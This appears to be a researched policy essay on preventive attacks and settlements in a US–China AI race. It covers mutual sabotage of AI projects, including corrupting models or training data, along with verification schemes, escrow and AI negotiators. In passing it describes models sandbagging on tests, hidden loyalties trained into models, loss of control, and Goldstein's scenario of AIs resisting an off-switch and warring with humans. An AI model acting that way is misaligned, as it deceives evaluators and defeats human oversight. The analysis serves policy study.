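| | 70% chance of another round | 30% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 54% | 55% |
| All offers, second time through | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of 70 cents or more, first time through | 43% | 24% |
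| Offers of 70 cents or more, second time through | 61% | 35% |

A longer future led to more rejections, as the theory predicts, and the effect was clearest for generous offers from players who had some experience. The difference across all offers was weaker, with a p-value of 0.08 the second time through and no sign of a difference the first time.

When power is about to shift, a longer future gives the side that is losing strength more reason to fight now, even though repeated dealing usually helps people cooperate when each can punish the other later. Tingley notes that McBride and Skaperdas independently found the same relationship with a different model. If the pattern holds for governments, the leaders who care most about the long-term future would be the hardest to reassure about a rival's AI.

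The players didn't follow the theory closely. With the longer future, they should have rejected every first offer, but even experienced players accepted 39 per cent of the generous ones. With the shorter future, responders rejected many offers because they were too low. The average offer the second time through was 63 cents, 10 cents below the least a responder should have accepted. Players moved closer to the theory as they gained experience. In a follow-up with students in a game theory class, those who had heard a lecture on repeated games were 9 percentage points more likely to reject first offers, but the margin of error ran from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely.

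The students played for a few dollars and could not make promises. Tingley kept the size of the power shift fixed and varied only how long the students could expect to keep dealing with each other. The results suggest that people notice when their strength is about to fall and sometimes fight because of it. The experiment can't show how large a shift people will tolerate, or whether a promise from the side gaining strength would have prevented fighting.

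## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI project?

The students in Tingley's experiment gave up 20 cents to reject an offer, whereas a government that attacked a rival's AI project could lose cities in retaliation. A rival's growing strength is therefore not enough to explain an attack. The government would also have to expect the attack to work and fear the rival's success more than retaliation.

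### The case for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers will disable any AI project that threatens to dominate them, and that the threat of sabotage will hold everyone back. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

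Suppose state B tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. Its rival, state A, is in danger if B loses control of the system and at B's mercy if B keeps control. Either way A's survival is at stake, so A will stop the project before B finishes it. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the great powers are already in this position and that the result may be a stalemate that delays superintelligence without a treaty.

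They describe several ways to stop a project, from the least violent to the most:

- spying on it, for example by breaking into its staff's phones and messaging software
- secretly damaging it, by corrupting the model or its training data or by making chips fail more often
- openly attacking its computers, cooling systems or power supply by hacking
- bombing its data centres or the power plants that feed them
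- threatening or attacking things that have nothing to do with AI

They expect A would probably not need bombs. Training runs are hard to predict even when nobody interferes, so B might not notice a subtle attack. If hacking failed, B would still have no good protection against missiles. Burying a data centre can take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. A could also sabotage the site while B was still digging.

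Whether A would really attack depends on what it fears and what an attack would cost. Let $q$ be A's estimate of the chance that B's project ends in disaster for A, because B dominates it or loses control of the AI, and count that disaster as a loss of 1. An attack that stops the project with probability $s$ and costs A an amount $k$, including any retaliation, is worthwhile if

$$sq > k.$$

Suppose secret sabotage has a 20 per cent chance of stopping the project and costs A 0.05. Missile strikes have an 80 per cent chance but cost 0.4, because they could start a war. This is what A gains on average from each, compared with doing nothing:

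| A's estimate of the chance of disaster | Secret sabotage | Missile strikes | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.03 | −0.32 | Do nothing |
| 40% | 0.03 | −0.08 | Sabotage |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.16 | Strike |

A does better to sabotage the project if its estimate is between 25 and about 58 per cent, and to bomb it if the estimate is higher. If sabotage worked 60 per cent of the time at the same cost, A would never choose bombing. Whether A would bomb a data centre therefore depends on how well its hackers could sabotage the project.

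A's threat deters B only if B expects A to succeed. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and B gets 0.5 if it holds back, 1 if its bid for superintelligence works, and 0.4 if A stops the bid, because B has then wasted its investment. B holds back only if it thinks A has more than an 83 per cent chance of stopping it. Nuclear deterrence works at much lower odds because the penalty is much worse. If A's attack led to a war in which B lost as much as the whole prize is worth, leaving it at −1, a chance of just over 25 per cent would be enough.

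So the threat is most effective when carrying it out might lead to war, but it can also cause that war. If B thinks that A has only an even chance of stopping B, B goes ahead. If A meant the threat, it then carries it out, and the two are in the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a state pursuing a decisive weapon could tempt its rivals to act before it is too late. They recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But neither attack happened, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Debs and Monteiro's comparison of Iraq with North Korea also suggests that governments prefer to attack rivals who cannot hit back hard.

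### Would anyone believe the threat?

RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected in March 2025 that the threat of sabotage is not very credible, that there is no obvious threshold for attacking, and that intelligence about a rival's progress is unreliable. Mazarr returns to these objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and proposes that the rivals rely on mutual restraint and resilience instead.

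Mueller's chapter in the Perry World House collection helps explain the credibility problem. He expects the nuclear arsenals of the United States and China to discourage large attacks on their AI industries. A more limited or ambiguous attack might not provoke a nuclear response, but it would probably do less damage. In the example above, sabotage that works 20 per cent of the time would not deter B, and B might doubt that A would dare to do more.

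B can't easily deter A from sabotage either. If B threatens to damage A's AI project in return, A may not mind, because a state that is losing the race could prefer that both projects be wrecked. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen. B would have to threaten something worse, and A might not believe the threat. If A expects its sabotage to go undetected, it has little reason to fear any punishment.

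Secrecy also creates a problem for supporters of deterrence, because a secret attack doesn't warn anyone. If B never learns why its training run failed, it will probably try again. If B mistakes an ordinary failure for an attack by A, it may retaliate.

The lack of a threshold is harder to fix. *Superintelligence Strategy* comes closest to one with the "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. But a developer can hand over its research to AI one task at a time. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides the coming years into phases according to which country has AGI, but warns that the phases may blur together if AGI does not arrive at one visible moment. Suppose B's progress raises A's estimate of the probability of disaster by one percentage point a month. When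 the estimate first becomes high enough to make a missile strike A's best choice, striking that month is only slightly better than waiting another, so A may keep waiting until B has finished.

A could announce a line that B must not cross. Mueller points out that this makes a threat more credible but also shows the opponent how far it can safely go. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options, and he notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade.

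AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) develops the complaint about intelligence. It argues that deterrence by sabotage depends on countries seeing each other's progress towards superintelligence, and that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. False alarms show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that B is secretly making a bid for superintelligence. A's spies would detect a real bid 80 per cent of the time, but they would also report one 10 per cent of the time when B was doing nothing unusual. If they raise the alarm, the chance that the bid is real is

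$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.30.$$

If A were certain that any real bid would end in disaster, sabotage would be worthwhile even though seven in ten alarms about a bid would be false.

*Superintelligence Strategy* offers partial answers. Hendrycks and colleagues want the great powers to spell out in advance which actions would follow which provocations, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a larger war. They also think that a state able to sabotage its rivals could use the threat to demand inspections, which would let it rely less on spies and leave ordinary AI services alone. But inspections would create an especially sharp form of the conflict that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, because B would be showing its data centres to the government that might attack them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem with AI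 inspectors that examine a project and report only whether it complies, though they call the idea speculative.

### Would the loser of the race be defenceless?

A would have much less reason to attack if it could survive losing. Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that a state with well-protected nuclear weapons could survive losing, and that AGI is unlikely to change this. He uses "AGI" for anything from current systems to superintelligence.

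Fearon begins with Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without defeating its army first. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a country like that would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now even the United States cannot safely invade North Korea, and has not been able to make it give up its weapons. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let one country conquer another that has nuclear weapons.

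He compares conflicts between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker side may outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, and a government fighting for its survival cares a great deal about the outcome.

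To undo this, AGI would have to enable a state either to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or to stop nearly all of those the rival launched. A surprise attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions. If an attack needed 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 37 per cent. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could also make the attack harder by adding decoys.

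Hacking might disable a country's nuclear command system, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The defender could disconnect the system more thoroughly from outside networks and protect its messages with codes printed on paper.

He thinks near-perfect missile defence is even less likely. An opponent could make its missiles change course unpredictably or surround them with decoys. It could also avoid missiles by smuggling small nuclear devices into the other country, as traffickers do with drugs, or by sending underwater drones into its ports. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

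Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he thinks universal mind control is fanciful. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that become a threat of their own accord. The second gap is serious because Hendrycks and colleagues give loss of control as a separate reason for sabotage. A's submarines, which would deter B's government, would not deter a superintelligence that B could no longer control and that did not fear retaliation. Suppose A thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that B would dominate it and a 25 per cent chance that B would lose control of its AI, which would be equally bad for A. A's estimate of the total chance of disaster is then 30 per cent, which is enough to justify sabotage in the example.

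The argument is stronger as a reply to the commitment problem. In the two-period example, A fights today, for an expected payoff of 1.2, because it expects B to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If A's nuclear weapons let it keep 0.3 of tomorrow's prize however strong B became, B could offer A all of today's prize, and A would get 1.3 by waiting. The same weapons also make fighting today more dangerous for both states.

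It matters what the 0.3 consists of, because nuclear weapons protect a government's territory and its hold on power much better than they protect its income or influence. A threat to use them over an unfair share of AI profits would be hard to believe. North Korea is secure against invasion, but few governments would be content with its position, and a great power that expected to end up in a similar one might still consider attacking.

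#### How fast could the balance change?

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between weapons that would let a state subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrents survived, and a "strategic monopoly" that would end nuclear deterrence as well. They think AI might find submarines by making the oceans transparent, locate mobile launchers, or provide a working missile shield. They also think it might produce weapons nobody has thought of, because they regard superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation.

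Fearon treats each of these as a problem a defender can work around. If submarines are no longer safe in the oceans, for instance, the United States could keep them in Lake Superior and China in Lake Qinghai. This argument assumes that the defender has time to adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI, each doing research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up AI progress only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

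Weapon designs have no military effect until someone builds and deploys them, which supports Fearon's argument. New weapons need factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Mueller assumes that AGI won't appear before the 2030s and will then take more than a few years to spread through a major economy and its armed forces. CNAS likewise argues that a state would have to turn AGI into wealth and power, which may sometimes be unworkable.

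Fearon's case is most persuasive about a complete disarming strike, which fails if even a few weapons survive, and less persuasive about the period in which a lead is growing. He accepts that AGI could weaken a rival's existing defences and drive both sides into an arms race, and that one side might gain a temporary advantage in conventional war by hacking the other's military networks. He thinks a calculated nuclear first strike would remain unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

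The disagreement about nuclear weapons also affects whether AI projects should be easy to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972, because a project that nobody can stop would end the standoff. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient so that rivals have less reason to attack it. If Fearon is right, resilience is the better choice, because a state could survive a rival's success and would have no reason to attack a project it couldn't stop. If a decisive advantage is likely, making projects harder to stop removes a restraint on a state seeking one.

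Resilience also has practical limits. Mueller notes that an attacker needs only one weak point, and that defences do little to deter attacks that cost almost nothing. In the example, a hacking campaign that costs A 0.001 is worthwhile even if it has a 1 per cent chance of working and A puts the chance of disaster at 15 per cent.

### Leaders act on what they believe

Even if Fearon is right, a government that disagrees with him might attack. Suppose the true chance that B's project would end in disaster for A is 5 per cent, but A's leaders believe it is 70 per cent. They would then calculate that missile strikes are their best choice. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what decision makers expect than on how close AGI is or what it would do. He cites Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as a case of strategic desperation leading to a disastrous war, and thinks Chinese leaders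 who faced a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel similarly.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out variables that shape the risk of preventive war and applies them to AGI. It covers states that might fight to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as states that might fight to deny them to a rival. The stronger side could therefore be the attacker, and Mueller cites the paper for the possibility that a state that already had AGI would attack others to keep its lead.

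The newsletter Import AI summarizes their conclusion as being that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It also describes a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Telling leaders that AI will transform the world may give them a reason to attack, but withholding this from them is hard to defend.

The dilemma is less severe if leaders hear the whole argument. A minister who learns that AGI may be powerful, but not that nuclear weapons would probably still deter its owner, has heard only the part that favors an attack. Warnings about loss of control make a race less appealing to the state that is ahead, as the trust dilemma showed, but they also give its rival another reason to stop the project by force.

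American officials seem to have heard mostly the half about power. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after ChatGPT's release, the idea became popular in American policy circles that AGI would come soon and suddenly and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. The Chinese government may not think this way. According to CNAS, AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the main goal of China's AI community. Mueller thinks China might be happy to let the Americans get there first, steal or copy what they built, and make better use of it. A government with that plan would have more reason to spy on American laboratories than to sabotage them.

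### Plans to strike data centres

The United States is currently ahead, so it has more reason to fear a Chinese attack than to launch its own. The CNAS report, published on 27 August 2026, considers what would happen if this changed. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He recommends that officials rehearse an American intervention against a Chinese AGI project, to work out what would warrant one and what form it should take. He also wants them to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China develops AGI first.

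TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the more violent options. Stokes writes that the United States could try to sabotage the leading state's systems by infiltration or hacking, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Missiles and bombs would be the final option, and he says they would carry the greatest risk of escalation. The executive summary recommends only an exercise and diplomatic talks with China about AI, although the headline makes it sound like a recommendation to bomb China. Stokes does include strikes before China has AGI among the possibilities, and he wants government agencies to work out what intelligence would justify extreme measures.

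That last suggestion answers part of the RAND analysts' criticism, because officials who decide in advance what evidence they need are less likely to panic and act on a bad report. But China can read the plans too. The state-run Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called the report highly inflammatory and compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It also warned that the ideas could become official policy, because people move between CNAS and the government. The commentary is not a government decision, and a state-run paper may want to make American policy look reckless. Still, if Chinese officials believed the warning, they would have a reason to hide their most advanced projects, making it harder for American intelligence to tell a real bid for superintelligence from a false alarm.

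In March 2026, Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain while Iran was fighting the United States. TechRadar claims that the strikes knocked American military capabilities offline, but it gives no evidence. The strikes show that a government at war will target data centres and that its missiles can reach them. But they were not preventive attacks on an AI project, since the war was already under way and Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

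Mueller had foreseen attacks of this kind. He wrote in 2025 that in a great-power war over Taiwan, for example, either side might strike the other's AI industry to weaken or coerce it, even if the war had not started over AI. The Gulf strikes are weak evidence of whether a state would take the much larger risk of starting such a war by bombing data centres on a nuclear power's own territory, because neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons and Iran was already under attack.

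## What could make a settlement hold?

Governments that consider bombing a rival's data centres can't see what the rival is building and don't trust it with a lead. A lasting settlement has to ease both fears, and they need different remedies. Inspections can show what a rival is doing now, but they don't bind it later. A heavy penalty can make a rival keep its word, but only if the others would notice when it doesn't. (Rivals who share all their information and still disagree about the future of AI need something else, a deal whose terms depend on what happens.)

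### Checking what a rival is doing

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, asked which AI agreements states could verify, meaning that each could judge whether the others were complying. They gave one answer for today and another for after five years of serious effort:

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
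| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Politics limits sharing because a state that sends knowledge or chips has to tolerate the risk that the receiver will misuse them. Pooling is easier because states that run an institution together can usually see what it does with their contributions. Harack and colleagues mention the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four neighbours set up after the Second World War to manage industries that every army depended on.

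Preparation would make the most difference to rules about data centres. Developers need algorithms, data and computing power, and only computing power comes from physical objects that inspectors can count. An agreement could therefore set a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as the quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into separate tasks. Inspectors have to locate the chips and check that nobody is using the known ones for a large training run. They may also have to check that developers' reported test results are authentic.

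Checking what chips are doing is harder than finding them, but it reveals more. One tool for this is hardware attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running. An inspector who trusts the key doesn't need to see the data. But the chip's maker might be able to forge the signature, so Beijing may not trust signatures from American chips.

Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that depends less on trusting the other side's chips. The parties would install simple verification devices in their data centres and build one more data centre that all of them had checked. The devices could record a fingerprint of each piece of work, and the shared centre could rerun a random sample and report only whether the work followed the rules. A small sample would be enough, because checking 1 per cent of all pieces would miss a forbidden training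 run of 500 recorded pieces less than 1 per cent of the time.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that such tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. That would ease the conflict between checking and secrecy that has blocked much arms control. This is still a forecast, and Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, lists research problems that need significant progress before states could confidently check rules on large-scale AI. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which may be harder to overcome. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods one by one for lessons about AI. Some of those methods may be useful even if Vaynman and Volpe are right that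 an AI version of the whole agency would fail.

### Making a broken promise expensive

Inspections would not restrain a rival that no longer cared whether anyone caught it. Patell and Guest look for promises that the United States would still keep after gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They consider four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when a country pays and whether the payment depends on what it does:

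| Signal | When the country pays | AI example | Patell and Guest's view of its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty | A damaged reputation is probably too small a cost to be convincing by itself |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Paying for research on making AI models follow their rules | An aggressive government would pay as well, then wait |
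| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund that research every year | The same |
| Reducible costs | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Leaving chips or money with a third party | Among the more promising, but the deposit may have to be enormous |

Research on making models follow rules is a weak signal for another reason. AI developers want obedient models anyway, so spending on this research shows little about how a government would treat its rivals.

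Patell and Guest use a small game to show how large the penalty has to be. B is about to gain a decisive advantage over A. If B is restrained, it gains nothing by dominating A, and if it is aggressive, it gains $V$. B can first make a promise that will cost it $m$ to break, and A then decides whether to attack. Every kind of B keeps the promise, and A can safely hold back, only if

$$m \ge V.$$

Suppose an aggressive B would gain 0.5 by dominating A. If the penalty for breaking its promise is 0.2, B can make the promise, break it later, and still gain 0.3. If the penalty is 0.5 or more, even an aggressive B does at least as well by keeping the promise. Both kinds of government would then make it, so A learns nothing about B's intentions from it, but no longer needs to know them. A large enough penalty would also help with the type shift problem, because a more ambitious government that took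 office later would face the same penalty. That government might still break the promise if it valued domination at more than the penalty.

Escrow is the most direct way to build such a penalty. B hands something valuable to an independent third party and loses the deposit if it breaks the promise. If B got the deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that B could leave in place indefinitely and still use, such as a large number of its AI chips. Another country would house the chips, B would use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if B tried to dominate anyone.

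In the example, depositing chips worth 0.5 to B would be enough if B had no way to get them back. But a country with a decisive advantage might take them by force, and if B had a 40 per cent chance of recapturing them before the host could destroy them, the deposit would have to be worth about 0.83. Because AI could also make B far richer, Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as B's economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. The host could also use the chips as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

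Because no single measure is strong enough, Patell and Guest recommend using several at once. Three safeguards that each had a 60 per cent chance of failing would all fail only 22 per cent of the time if they failed independently. That is below the 30 per cent risk at which A, in the earlier example, would rather attack. But B's sudden rise to overwhelming power could defeat all three at once, which would keep the risk close to 60 per cent.

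### Removing the ability to dominate

Patell and Guest also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, steps taken now that would make it very hard or impossible for B to dominate A later. B could build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, or that have these abilities but refuse to use them against other countries.

The refusal could come from a model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. The United States has pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty, for example in the UN Charter. American developers could write the same principle into their specifications and train their models to follow it. The government could add a public procedure for changing the text and an audit whenever anyone removed the protection. Patell and Guest think this would have some value as a signal even if officials could get around it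 fairly easily.

Turning the signal into a guarantee would take much more. Users still get models to do things that developers have tried to prevent. A would have to believe that B had no other powerful models and that nobody had altered the protected ones. Even a model that refused to plan an attack might help with ordinary science that B then used to make weapons. It might also help build a successor without the protection. Each generation could refuse to help build an unprotected successor, but Patell and Guest point out that this would make it harder for developers to correct mistakes and could entrench bad principles as firmly as good ones.

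Restrictions could instead apply to the weapons. Patell and Guest borrow the idea of an "active shield" from Drexler, who described weapons that work only for defence. One simple version would be a missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace. This would be easier to agree on than a weapon that fires only after an enemy attack. The missile only has to detect its own location, but the other weapon has to determine who started a war, and both sides would have reason to deceive it. Active shields would also have to make up much of B's arsenal, since A would still fear B's other weapons.

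B could also set up an automatic punishment for itself, such as a switch that cuts the power to its military data centres if it launches a first strike. Similarly, under the nuclear deal with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. But a rival might be able to fake the evidence that triggers the punishment, so a very severe one would be dangerous even for a country that had kept its word.

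Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like escrow, active shields or automatic punishment today. Some milder steps have a drawback too, because foreign governments might conclude that AI-designed weapons were close if Washington promised to use them only in response to aggression or gave Congress more oversight of them.

### Building one system together

Rivals could avoid much of this if no side got ahead alone. In a joint project, they would pool chips and researchers, build one system, and divide its benefits.

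The parties would have to agree on the system's purpose. In principle, they could define it with Critch and Russell's weights on each party's utility, but negotiators would probably argue over a model specification, since nobody can write down a government's utility function. They would also need rules about who may change the specification, how much of the system's time each party gets, and what a party may take with it if it leaves. A party that left with a copy of the system's weights could retrain it for its own purposes.

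Testing such a system only at the end would not be enough to verify it. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test, among the open problems of evaluation, and one party's engineers might have trained in a hidden loyalty that no test triggered. Each party would therefore want to check the data, code and hardware during training. Harack and colleagues discuss a neutral data centre verified by all sides, which would suit this purpose. They also consider pooling the only kind of agreement that is fully verifiable today, though a shared superintelligence would be much harder to verify than pooled coal and steel were.

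The parties could see everything inside the joint project and still miss a secret second one. Suppose the joint project gives A and B half the prize each, worth 0.5. If A secretly builds its own system and B doesn't notice, A has a 40 per cent chance of overtaking the joint project and taking the whole prize, and otherwise keeps its half, for an average of 0.7. If B finds out, the deal collapses into a race worth 0.35 to each. A does better to cheat unless B has at least a 57 per cent chance of catching it.

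If the joint project is so far ahead that a secret rival would have only a 10 per cent chance of overtaking it, cheating is worth 0.55 to A when B doesn't notice, and a 25 per cent chance of getting caught is enough to deter A. The more the parties contribute to the joint project, the less reliable their inspections need to be. A slow joint project would be tempting to cheat on, even if it were very safe.

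Hidden chips also become more dangerous over time. If a training run needs 100,000 chips for three months, a party that has hidden 10,000 would need 30 months. But if better algorithms halve the computing needed every year, then after three years those 10,000 chips could do the same run in less than four months. A chip count that was accurate enough when the parties signed the deal might not be later, so they would have to keep making it more accurate.

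### Would the rivals cheat anyway?

Sceptics of AI arms control think these schemes are naive about governments. Dan Hendrycks and a colleague claimed in 2025 that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest, who quote this claim, reply that it ignores the possibility of earning trust through restraint. A tougher version of the objection is that a government might sign any agreement, slow down its rivals, and secretly continue its own AI development.

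Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification would let the two countries slow down together without having to trust each other, and cites nuclear arms control as a precedent. Harack and colleagues point to the end of the Cold War, when new ways of checking missiles widened the range of realistic agreements and helped make possible the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. They also try to plan for determined cheats by assuming that a developer can train a large model across many small data centres, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and spies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work.

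The example of a secret project shows that inspectors don't need to be perfect, because they only have to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile. But they do need enough time to find the project. If they have a 10 per cent chance of finding a secret project in any month, they have a 47 per cent chance of finding one that takes six months and a 61 per cent chance of finding one that takes nine. In the example, only the six-month project would be worth starting. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest if a small team could make decisive progress quickly, because a rival might not learn of the violation until it could no longer respond.

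They can also point to the trade truce that the United States and China agreed on in October 2025. According to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*, Washington says that Beijing has not kept its promise to ease supplies of rare earth metals. Yet the truce was still in force a year later, and China had suspended some of its export restrictions until January 2027. Each country could tolerate partial cheating because it could still impose tariffs or withhold minerals. An AI agreement could similarly survive small violations as long as neither side was close to a decisive advantage.

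### Would AI negotiators do better?

Rivals might let AI systems bargain for them. The optimistic argument is that two very capable systems with the same evidence would agree on how a war would probably end. The rivals could then split the whole prize in proportion to each side's chance of winning, instead of fighting a war that would destroy part of it.

This removes mutual optimism, but not disagreement over how to split what a deal saves. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 essay, shows how capable agents could still end up fighting over the split. In its model, two agents, Alice and Bob, can make fully believable promises about their future behaviour, which humans mostly can't. Each eventually chooses a "program", a procedure that sets what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. Alice's program might demand everything if it could prove that Bob would give in, and otherwise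 insist on at least half.

Until each agent can verify which program the other has chosen, either may commit to a high demand in the hope that the other will adapt, and the two demands may add up to more than the whole prize.

This can happen even if both agents are rational. Suppose that a fight is worth 35 out of 100 to each agent, and that each can either commit to demanding 60 or stay flexible. Two flexible agents get 50 each, and a flexible agent facing a committed one accepts 40. Alice does better by committing if she thinks the chance that Bob has already committed is below two thirds. If Bob thinks the same about her, both commit and they fight, even though they agree on the odds of winning and neither has hidden its strength.

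The essay explains why Alice might choose not to look at what Bob has done before she commits, even if she could. Bob gains from committing first only if he expects Alice to find out and give way, so she may persuade him not to try by refusing to receive the news. Bob can do the same, and then neither knows what the other has committed to.

An agent could soften its commitment so that a clash wasted less. A reader's comment below the essay proposes that an agent demanding 51 per cent of the prize should destroy anything the other takes beyond 49 per cent, plus another half point for each point its own share falls short of 51. Two such agents would end up with 47 per cent each, wasting 6 per cent of the prize instead of fighting over all of it.

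The essay leaves out private information, unreliable promises and encounters among more than two agents. Its result therefore shows only what could happen, but it matters to anyone who hopes that better bargainers will find a deal. Rivals who used AI negotiators would want to agree on how the systems may commit themselves before either system had done so.

#### AI as the other side

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers AI systems that bargain for themselves, with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He argues that the usual causes of war would be especially strong between these systems and humans.

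Humans and AIs would both find it hard to estimate their odds of winning a war against each other. No such war has ever been fought, benchmark scores don't translate into chances of victory, and biological weapons might not harm AIs at all. AIs might also interpret the same evidence differently from us. Goldstein adds that many people may refuse to believe AIs can be serious opponents, and so feel certain that humanity would win. This is an extreme form of the optimism that can rule out a deal.

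The balance of power would also keep changing. AI systems improve with more computing power and data, sometimes in sudden jumps, and might come to improve themselves. The obvious concessions would change the balance further. Accepting an off-switch would weaken AIs in the next round of talks, while accepting the AIs' right to improve themselves would weaken humans.

Goldstein's most original point is about keeping a war limited. In his game, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. A side that wages total war on an opponent that holds back gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies gain that confidence partly from shared landmarks, which Thomas Schelling called focal points, such as a coastline, the line between soldiers and civilians, or the ban on poison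 gas. An AI might have no cities or civilians of its own, so it would lose nothing comparable if it attacked ours.

He proposes remedies for each problem:

- better measurement of AI abilities, and research into how AI systems reach their decisions
- limits on how fast AI improves, and on AI systems improving one another
- clearer parallels between the two sides, perhaps including a territory for AIs, such as Antarctica
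- property and contract rights for AIs, so that both sides gain from trade

The last two are hard to reconcile with the second. AIs that owned land and companies could use the income to become stronger, and Goldstein himself treats that growth in strength as a cause of war.

AIs negotiating for rival governments would avoid some of these difficulties. Systems trained in similar ways might interpret evidence alike, and the governments would still have cities to protect. But power could shift between the governments just as quickly, and a government might overrule its AI if a compromise looked like a malfunction.

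### How far did the rivals get in 2026?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of the most advanced models. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from Russian state media, says that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would admit them too.

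So the company that matched Anthropic matched the step that didn't require it to slow down. A company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by slowing down alone, which would make it fall behind its competitors. This fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma. Evaluators could help solve the trust dilemma if they could tell competitors whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace.

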